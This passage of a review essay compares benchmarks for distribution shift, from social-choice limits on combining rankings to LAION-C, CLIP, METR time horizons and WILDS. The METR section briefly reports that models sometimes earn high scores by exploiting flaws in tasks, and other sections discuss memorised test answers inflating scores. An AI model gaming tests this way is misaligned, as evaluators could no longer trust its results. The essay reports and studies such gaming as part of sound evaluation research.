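Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the last one. They built Animals vs. Plants to have no usable shortcut, so its failure suggests that the test works. The other six benchmarks pass, but there is no fixed threshold for passing, and MetaShift's spread across methods is barely larger than ImageNetBG's.

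The conclusion about MultiNLI is less certain. It is one of only two text datasets, so its last score must depend largely on comparisons with image benchmarks. Yet Bell and colleagues say elsewhere that values of K from a language model and an image model aren't comparable.

They advise developers to calculate K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that performs best on it. To test this advice, they treated each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the method a developer would have chosen by following each rule.

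| New problem | Best average on all benchmarks | Best average on valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
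| Dollar Street (household objects) | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |

The closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight, but most of the gains are small and one of the losses is large. Averaged over all eight, the three rules score 71.5%, 72.3% and 71.8%, so dropping the invalid benchmarks helped slightly more than choosing the closest one. Two of the eight matches were also easy, because Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by giving the Waterbirds images urban and rural backgrounds. Choosing a similar benchmark makes sense, but K measures only one kind of similarity between problems.

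### How the choice of summary picks the winner

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, to the problem of combining scores. It treats models as candidates and tasks as voters. Some benchmarks average the scores, and others use only each task's ranking of the models.

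A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 can be adapted to show the limits of combining model rankings from several tasks. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that works for every possible set of rankings can meet all three of the following conditions. First, no single task may determine the final ranking by itself. Second, if every task ranks one model above another, the final ranking must too. Third, the final order of two models may depend only on how each task orders those two.

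The table illustrates what can go wrong, using invented accuracies for three methods under three shifts. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other methods that it wins, averaged over the shifts.

| Method | New hospital | Blurred images | Reversed shortcut | Mean | Lowest score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 50% | 73.3% | 50% | 67% |
| B | 88% | 78% | 56% | 74.0% | 56% | 50% |
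| C | 80% | 70% | 66% | 72.0% | 66% | 33% |

B has the best mean, C the best lowest score and A the best win rate. Suppose someone submits two versions of a weaker method, D. Both score below A, B and C on the first two shifts and fall between B and A on the third. Adding them gives no reason to prefer A or B, but because B beats them on every shift, its win rate rises to 75%. A's stays at 67%, so B now ranks first on win rate.

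Adding D doesn't change the means, but rescaling a task can. Suppose all three tasks have yes-or-no answers, and someone replaces half of the labels in the reversed-shortcut test with coin flips. Each score on that test moves halfway towards 50%, giving 50%, 53% and 58%. The order on every shift stays the same, but A now has the highest mean, at 73.3% against 73.0% for B.

### Diversity against stability

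Zhang and Hardt call such changes irrelevant, and define a benchmark's sensitivity as the largest change in ranking they can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, they add random labels to some tasks. If a benchmark uses win rates, they start with the top fifth of the models and add other models. They usually measure the change in ranking as the share of model pairs that swap places.

Their measure of diversity is based on how much the tasks disagree about the ranking. For m models and n tasks, it is

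W = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

To get S, they add up each model's ranks over all tasks, subtract the average of these totals from each total, square the differences and sum them. W is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the example above, the rank totals are 5, 6 and 7, so S is 2 and W is 1 − 24/216, or 0.89.

Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, covering language, images and code. Rankings were more sensitive on more diverse benchmarks. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and label noise could swap the order of 12% of model pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense, had a diversity of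 0.82, and label noise could swap 54%. Zhang and Hardt maintain these measurements on their website, BenchBench.

None of the 18 is a suite of distribution shifts, though the robustness section of HELM, a large benchmark for language models, comes closest. But the argument doesn't depend on what the tasks are about, and the results in *OoD-Bench* show the same weakness, since IRM has the highest average there because of a single dataset.

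Some of these changes are hard to call "irrelevant". Zhang and Hardt search for the most disruptive noise and allow it to replace up to about 99% of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task from the average. In effect, they test how far the ranking could change if the designers had weighted the tasks differently. The weights can change the order only when models rank differently on different tasks, so some trade-off between diversity and stability is unavoidable. With at least half of each task's labels intact, noise could swap only 13% of the pairs of models on OpenLLM.

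Changing which models are compared can affect their ranking in ordinary use too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on accuracy, speed and output length. On 44 of 57 exam subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others.

### Mean, worst case or ranks?

A simple mean suits users who meet every shift equally often, but other users need different weights. In the example, suppose the shortcut is reversed in a share w of a user's cases, and the rest are split equally between the other two shifts. The expected accuracies are then 85 − 35w for A, 83 − 27w for B and 75 − 9w for C. A is the best choice if w is below 25%, B if it is between 25% and 44%, and C if it is higher. A mean can also hide failures within a single dataset, and OODSelect searches for these.

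The lowest score doesn't depend on which other methods are on the leaderboard, and it suits users who can't accept failure under any shift. But most of a suite may have no effect on it. All three methods in the example have their lowest score on the reversed shortcut, so deleting the other two tests wouldn't change any result. The same happens if one test is harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to shift.

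A model with high worst-group accuracy can also do worse on other measures that users need. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 45 healthy patients, while another finds 80 and wrongly flags 180. If the two groups are ill and healthy patients, the second model has higher worst-group accuracy (80% versus 50%) but lower precision (31% versus 53%). On CheXpert, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 41.7% to 75.8%, but a hospital would also want to know how many more false alarms it produced.

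The choice of metric also matters during training, because developers use a metric to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues compared several metrics for this purpose on six datasets. When they stopped at the best overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was an average of 15.0 points lower than at the best possible stopping point. The gap was only 1.8 points when they stopped at the best accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels.

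Win rates can combine tests that use different metrics, such as the F1 scores, accuracies and correlations in WILDS. But they ignore the size of each win, so beating a rival by 0.1 points counts as much as beating it by 20. They are also hard to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to reach first place. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under win rates and 13 under the mean. This assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and has no effect on the others, so the actual numbers would differ. HELM originally used win rates, but its makers switched to mean scores for a 2025 version, partly because win rates depend on which models are included.

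Another option is to compare methods in pairs and prefer the one that wins on more shifts. A then beats B and C by two shifts to one, and adding D doesn't change that. But this rule ranks A first even though A does no better than guessing on the third shift. With other results, the rule can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### One number or a profile

Hendrycks and Woodside favour a single fixed score because it is easy to remember. It also makes it harder for the developers of a new method to report only the shifts on which the method does well. The alternative is a profile, which gives a separate score for each shift. A profile takes no extra computing, because researchers need those scores to calculate the average, and it lets users apply their own weights.

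A suite can publish both a headline score and a profile of results by shift, as long as the designers choose the headline measure in advance and explain its weights. The headline score loses little information if the best methods are mostly the same across shifts, but otherwise a narrow lead may reflect the weights more than the quality of the methods. *Metritocracy* (2025) studies the related problem of choosing a small set of metrics that still represents a larger one, and its approach could keep the profile short enough to read.

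*Beyond Arrow* includes a procedure for deciding how much of a ranking to report. Researchers first check whether pairwise majorities give a consistent order. If not, they look for one model that beats every other. If there is none, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and the conflicting results within the group. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a single winner. The procedure narrowed the models to a shortlist for all but one of the remaining 19.

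## What changes when models are trained on most of the web?

A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to the data a model learned from. When researchers trained classifiers on ImageNet alone, they could check that it contained few sketches or blurred photographs. Many models now learn from billions of web pages and images, and their developers often don't disclose which ones, so other researchers can't tell whether a test set is new to the model.

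Training on most of the web does the most harm to the benchmarks that are easiest to use. If anyone can download a fixed set of questions, a web crawler collecting training data can download it too, perhaps with the answers. Suppose model A can answer 65% of unfamiliar questions and has never seen the test, while model B can answer only 60% but has memorised a fifth of the test. Model B scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% and ranks above model A, which scores 65%.

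A model may also have seen thousands of pictures similar to the test pictures, even if it has seen none of the test pictures. Training on blurred photographs will probably help it read a user's blurred photographs, but its score on blurred pictures no longer shows how it would cope with something unfamiliar.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. They easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures. They therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

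- Mosaic rebuilds a photograph from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the picture and its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes pieces of other images on top.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

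Li and colleagues chose these six distortions from a larger pool after finding that models performed well on simpler ones. Each interferes with a different visual cue. For example, Vertical Lines and Glitched destroy texture, while Mosaic and Stickers add misleading details that a model must ignore in favour of the whole picture. The test has 273 photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Applying each distortion to every photograph at five intensities produces 131,040 images.

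To check that the new images are less familiar, Li and colleagues compared a CLIP model's features for them with its features for LAION images. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. They also point out that models score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, because an image can also be hard when the distortion has hidden the object. They had set the highest distortion intensities so that either people or a standard model would do no better than guessing.

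A further experiment helps separate the two. Li and colleagues took a large web-trained model and trained it further on 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
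| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Average of the six | 57.2% | 87.7% |
| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The model originally lost 43 points to the distortions but only about 12 after training on them, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity. This also shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its value if its distortions became common in training data. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but the dataset is public.

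### Models against people

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a cash bonus for high scores. The researchers collected 11,400 answers and compared the best person with the best of 58 models for each distortion.

People and models did about equally well on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did far better than the best person. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people had easily beaten the models.

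The near-ties are less certain than the large leads. If the students' answers were spread evenly, each person saw only 20 pictures at each intensity of each distortion. At 50% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 11 points, so luck could have raised a top human score considerably. The time limit may also have lowered people's accuracy.

Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

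κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. κ measures agreement beyond this chance level. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels, among other clues. High accuracy on LAION-C could therefore depend partly on shortcuts that the distortions leave intact.

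LAION-C gives up realism to get unfamiliar images. One of its distortions, for example, turns a picture of a boat into a mosaic of other pictures, which no camera would do. Gains on synthetic shifts tend to carry over to natural shifts that resemble them, but Li and colleagues designed these distortions to resemble almost nothing. They describe LAION-C as a stand-in for unforeseen problems, but they didn't check whether its ranking of models predicts performance on any natural shift that is new to the models. For someone choosing a model to classify blurred photographs, ImageNet-C is still the more relevant test, even if the model has seen plenty of blur.

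### Domains that CLIP already knows

Familiarity also affects benchmarks of unaltered images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match web images with their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a sketch of a dog". Benchmarks such as PACS treat sketches as an unseen domain, but CLIP's training data probably included many sketches.

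In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how unusual each domain in the standard benchmarks is to a model that has learned another domain. The domains within a benchmark were poorly separated. Son and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy for models like CLIP and may overstate their robustness.

They therefore trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They gave each dataset an OOD score, which averaged how unusual its images looked compared with ImageNet's and how much its class names differed from ImageNet's. The higher the OOD score, the less the extra training helped (correlation −0.76), and on the most distant datasets it tended to do harm.

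This is a harder test, but it measures a different kind of shift. The image score alone correlated at only −0.10 with the benefit of training, compared with −0.61 for the class-name score. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from new categories, whereas a benchmark like PACS keeps the categories fixed and changes the style. The scores are also relative to ImageNet, so a dataset far from ImageNet may still be familiar to CLIP. In that case, a drop shows how much CLIP forgot during the extra training.

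Retraining CLIP without any sketches or clip art would be very expensive, so Son and colleagues tried to make it forget them. They used DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, and trained CLIP until its features for these images resembled its features for random noise. At the same time, they trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. The middle column shows a control model that had only the ordinary training:

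| Test data | Original CLIP | Ordinary training only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of all six DomainNet styles | 51.8% | 51.3% | 42.2% |
| Average of the 33 other datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Forgetting lowered CLIP's score by 9 points on DomainNet and by 4 points on the other datasets, so nearly half of the DomainNet loss may be general damage. A model that has learned to treat sketches as noise is also probably worse at them than one that has never seen any. The experiment supports the suspicion that CLIP's good scores depend on familiar domains, but it can't show what CLIP would have scored if it had been trained without sketches.

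### Several signals at once

Another approach is to test models whose task training is known on data that are less common on the web. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine several signals, such as video and sound. Its six datasets cover human and animal actions, faults in electric motors, and the sentiment of speakers in videos.

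The benchmark tests four situations. In the first, a model learns from several domains and is tested on a new one, such as a different kitchen. In the second, it learns from only one domain. In the third, a signal in the new domain is damaged, for example by wind noise in the audio. In the fourth, a signal is missing, as when a sensor fails.

Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. They tuned every method equally, using only data from the training domains, as DomainBed's simplest rule requires. The table shows accuracy in the first situation, with all available signals:

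| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Model trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 74.5% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that no specialised method is best everywhere and that these methods are only marginally better than ERM. The results support the first conclusion well. MBCD, for example, had the highest average in two of the four kitchen comparisons but was worse than ERM on motors. The second conclusion seems too pessimistic. MOOSA, which trains a model on extra tasks such as predicting one signal from another, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains. Its lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points and averaged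 3.5. These comparisons share datasets, and choosing MOOSA after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates its advantage, but in DomainBed's first study no method beat ERM by more than one point on average.

Adding more signals didn't always help. In tests on actions by people, animals and cartoon figures, ERM scored 68.9% with video and sound, but 67.9% when a measure of motion between frames was added. All the methods lost a lot of accuracy when signals were damaged or missing.

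MMDG-Bench measures shift more clearly than most tests of web-trained models. Its motor networks were trained on vibration and sound recordings from known operating conditions, then tested on a condition they had not seen. On the hardest condition, the best method reached only 51.1%, while a network trained on that condition reached 99.8%. The shift is less clear for the action and sentiment models because parts of them were pretrained on large collections of video, sound or text.

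### Altered questions for language models

Early shift benchmarks for text also relied on known training data. BOSS, a suite from 2023, covers five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each task, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on three others with different kinds of text. But current language models can do such tasks without this training, so none of the datasets is clearly in-distribution for them, and BOSS mostly measures their general ability.

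One alternative is to alter existing questions. A program can change the numbers in a maths problem and work out the new answer, so each new question takes almost no work to write or score. If a model solves the original but not the altered version, it may have memorized the answer or relied on a detail that changed. The comparison measures a real shift, but usually a narrow one, because the altered questions keep the form and subject of the originals.

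Keeping test questions separate from training questions may not be enough, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer questions and a program rewards correct answers. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then measured the gap between them:

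gap = (accuracy after training on test questions − accuracy after training on training questions) / accuracy after training on test questions

On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, a small open model's score rose from 52.2% to 75.2% after training on the training questions, and to 75.6% after training on the test questions. The gap between the two results was about 0.5% of the higher score. It was also close to zero on three sets of maths problems. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, the gap on one of those maths sets was 35%.

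Chen and colleagues take the small gap to mean that the test sets can no longer measure generalization. Another explanation is that reinforcement learning doesn't encourage much memorization, since it trains the model on rewards rather than written answers. The small gap would then be partly good news. The gap also doesn't rule out that the original model had already been trained on some of the questions.

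Their other tests are better measures of shift. They sorted 44,785 problems by meaning, trained models on 2,000 similar ones and tested them on problems further away in meaning. They also used counterfactual questions meant to separate reasoning from memory. The models struggled on both kinds of test despite their high benchmark scores. All these tests can be scored automatically, but they measure shift only relative to the last stage of training. Problems far from those 2,000 may still have been common in the web data the models learned from first.

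### Tests drawn from professional work

The other alternative is to give models the kind of work that people are paid to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it turns the results into one number. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time t:

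log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success, β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, if h is 16 hours and the odds of success double each time the task length halves, the model has a 50% chance of success on a 16-hour task, 67% on an 8-hour task and 80% on a 4-hour task.

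METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports on public models' ability to do AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months on METR's earlier tasks, or an eightfold increase in a year.

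A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

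Long tasks also take a lot of work to prepare. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of 30 hours would take 1,800 hours of skilled work. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Scoring is slow too, even though a program can check the results. METR runs each task six times, and its staff then look for runs in which the model got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. This takes at least one to two weeks per model. METR also keeps some tasks private, which makes it less likely that models have seen them but prevents other groups from running the same test.

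### Work that is hard to score

Tasks that a program can check are convenient for benchmarks and also for training, since reinforcement learning needs a way to reward correct answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The tests that are easiest to score may therefore be the least representative of other work.

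METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

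These results are harder to interpret than a time horizon. An expert has to read every design, which limits the number of designs, and another group of experts might apply a different standard. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Companies can also evaluate their models on employees' own work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from its staff than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with METR-style time horizons at an 80% success rate. The METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as that on Google's. But Naam's figures come from converting scores on another index into METR's units, so conversion error could explain part of the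 gap.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't measure the effect of distribution shift, because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, in how much background knowledge they require and in how people judge success. To measure a shift, researchers need to know what the model learned from, or at least compare matched tasks that differ in one known way. By that standard, most work-based tests measure general ability:

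| Test of a language model | Cost of scoring | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public question set | Very low | General ability, plus any memory of the answers |
| Original and altered questions | Very low if a program can work out the new answers | A narrow shift |
| Problems unlike those in a known training set | Very low if the answers are checkable | Shift from that training set |
| METR's checkable tasks | Human timing, repeated runs and a review for exploits | General ability at software work |
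| Tasks that experts judge | Expert time for every answer | General ability at that kind of work |

An employer may want to know about general ability, but the choice of scoring rule still matters. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. For example, a program might pass every automatic test but still be too badly organised for a company to use.

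## Which kind of suite suits which purpose, and can the two be combined?

A researcher who wants to know why a model fails needs control more than realism, so a stress-test suite that changes one factor at a time fits best. The researcher still has to check on real data that the same factor explains the model's failures there.

Someone developing a general training method needs a suite with both diversity shift and correlation shift, several labelled training domains and rules against tuning on test data. Development takes hundreds of training runs, so it makes sense to try ideas on stress tests that need little compute and keep an application-derived suite for the final comparison.

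To compare models over time, researchers need fixed data and metrics, and error bars. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that 14 lacked both repeated runs and any measure of uncertainty, so users couldn't tell small improvements from noise. They also note that benchmarks with changing questions may avoid saturation and leaks into training data, but make results harder to compare. If designers have to change a test, they can run some older models on the new version to link the two sets of scores.

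A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs data, a metric and a cut-off that match its own work. Public suites can help it draw up a shortlist, but according to Reuel and colleagues, most benchmarks show only which of two models is better, not whether either is good enough.

| Purpose | Properties that matter most | Suite to use | What the suite can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a model fails | One known change at a time, adjustable severity | Stress-test suite | Shifts that are as common as in real use |
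| Developing general methods | Varied shifts, several training domains, strict tuning rules | Stress tests for early trials, an application-derived suite for the final comparison | A close match to any one user's needs |
| Comparing models over time | Fixed data and metric, error bars, test data the models haven't seen | Either kind, if it stays fixed and available | Up-to-date data |
| Deciding whether to deploy in one setting | Local data, the real task, a suitable metric and cut-off | Application-derived suite built from the setting's own records | Comparability with other groups' results |

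Several groups have tried to get control and realism in the same suite.

### Real images, controlled split

BREEDS leaves the photographs unaltered and controls only which ones go into training. Santurkar and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, then randomly assigned half of the original classes in each group to training and half to testing. They began with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, but it groups umbrellas with roofs as "coverings", and its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as the one for cats. They therefore regrouped the classes by hand according to appearance. One of the four tasks has 13 broad classes, such as "mammal", each containing 20 ImageNet classes.

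As a check that the task was fair, people saw training images in two unnamed groups and sorted test images into the same groups. They did only slightly worse on unfamiliar kinds of object than on familiar ones. The best model beat people on the familiar kinds in this two-group version but did worse than them on the unfamiliar ones. On the full tasks, models usually lost more than 30 points on unfamiliar kinds.

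Because the split is random, neither half should be much harder than the other. The researchers could also train models on the test half for comparison, which WILDS could rarely do. The extra work is small, since designers sort class names, not images.

The main drawback is that the shift is less realistic, because a developer who needed to recognise dogs would collect more breeds. Control over the shift is also incomplete because breeds differ in size, colour and usual background, so researchers know which breeds were missing from training but not which feature misled the model. A model pretrained on all of ImageNet has already seen the "unseen" breeds, so the test works only for models trained without them.

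### Generated images

*Spawrious* also controls the background. It used an image generator to make 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as beach, jungle and snow. It then used a second model to caption each picture and kept those whose captions contained key words such as "dog".

In the simpler version, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of the pictures in one training set and 87% in another. The remaining pictures show all breeds against one shared background. The difference between 97% and 87% is some evidence, which a training method can use, that the background is unreliable. At test time, the breeds appear against different backgrounds. In the harder version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, and the pairs swap at test time.

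All the methods scored 98–99% on in-distribution pictures. Across six shifted test sets, ERM with a ResNet-50 averaged 70.2% and CORAL averaged 77.5%. That gap is far larger than any in DomainBed's averages, which fits the argument that specialised methods can help if a benchmark contains a harmful shortcut. However, the ranking depends on the network. MMD-AAE was the best of six methods with a ResNet-18 but almost the worst with a ResNet-50.

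The designers also used ERM's performance to choose the final combinations of breed and background, which may put ERM at a disadvantage, much as using ResNet-50 to filter ImageNet-A put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since ERM trailed CORAL by 12 points even on the easiest of the simpler sets.

Generated pictures make it easy to set a correlation exactly, but the designer still has to choose its strength. In *Spawrious*, the link between background and class in the training data fails completely at test time, and nobody has shown that this happens in any application. The suite also covers only backgrounds, though the paper notes that shortcuts can be part of the object itself, such as the label on a hard disk.

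### Corruptions chosen to track natural shifts

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a selection of synthetic corruptions that would better predict results on natural test sets. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training a model on one protects it against the other.

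Let R be a model's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, and let G(a, b) be the rise in R on corruption b when a model also trains on corruption a. The overlap of corruptions 1 and 2 is

O = max{0, ½ × [G(1, 2)/G(2, 2) + G(2, 1)/G(1, 1)]}

Suppose training on noise protects against blur half as well as training on blur does, and training on blur protects against noise a tenth as well as training on noise does. The overlap is then (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3.

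The researchers grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five roughly correspond to blurs, lighting, colour, fine-grained damage and changes of position or shape, while the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 models, the average correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another was 0.67 within the same category, compared with 0.10 across different categories.

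They then put together thousands of random suites and compared the models' drops in accuracy on each suite with their drops on five natural test sets:

| Suite | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with natural test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 categories, 3 from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 from each | 12 | 0.740 |
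| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Covering more categories helped even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Balance also helped, since the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when the researchers made the 12-corruption suites as uneven as they could.

The average gain in correlation over ImageNet-C is only 0.046, and it varies between test sets. The correlation rose from 0.565 to 0.707 on ImageNet-R but fell from 0.857 to 0.785 on ImageNetV2. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87, so the average gain might not hold for other models. Testing both suites on the same models does remove some of the noise. Laugros and colleagues measured plain drops in accuracy, so the models' general ability may account for part of every correlation in the table.

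The method is easy for users, who still only have to run a program on existing images. But designers have to train a network for every candidate corruption, and they need natural test sets to confirm that the selection works.

### More training data, same test

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) gives a realistic suite more training data instead of making a stress test more realistic. The extended suite, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Hospitals, for example, store many slides that no pathologist has annotated, so a developer could plausibly obtain some, even from the hospital where the program will run. The researchers left out code completion because a piece of code always contains the answer, so it can't serve as an unlabelled example.

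The WILDS update that added unlabelled data did not change the labelled data or the metrics, so, as the project page notes, all earlier results remain directly comparable. The WILDS maintainers ask anyone who uses the unlabelled data to state which kind they used.

The table shows OOD results for three of the methods that use unlabelled data. FixMatch trains on the model's own predictions, which it updates throughout training. Noisy Student finishes training one model, then uses its predictions to train the next. SwAV first learns features from the unlabelled images, then trains on labels.

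| Method | Tumours (accuracy) | Land use (worst-region accuracy) | Wildlife (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| ERM with altered training images | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| ERM with true labels for the extra images | not tested | 58.7 | 44.0 |

FixMatch did very well in the same researchers' test on DomainNet, where a model learns from photographs and is tested on sketches. But on the tumour slides, it was 11 points worse than ERM with altered training images. A developer who had compared methods only on sketches could have chosen one that makes results worse on tumour slides. This is good evidence for making the final comparison on data from the intended application.

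For tumours and land use, the unlabelled images came from the test domains, so the gains apply to developers who can get images from the new hospital or region in advance and might not carry over to those who can't. For the wildlife photographs, the extra images came from other cameras, and no method improved on ERM. The suite also became more computationally demanding. Sagawa and colleagues used 7,000 hours of graphics-processor time to run more than 600 experiments.

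### Several shifts at once

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* combines controlled and real datasets to test 26 methods, with over 100,000 trained models. Five of its eight datasets have labels for attributes such as shape, colour and size. By choosing which images go into training, the researchers can tie one attribute to the correct answer in 99% of images, make some values of an attribute rare, or leave a value out. They can also apply these shifts to different attributes at once. Every combination of attribute values is equally common in the test set. The other three datasets are the wildlife, satellite and tumour images from WILDS.

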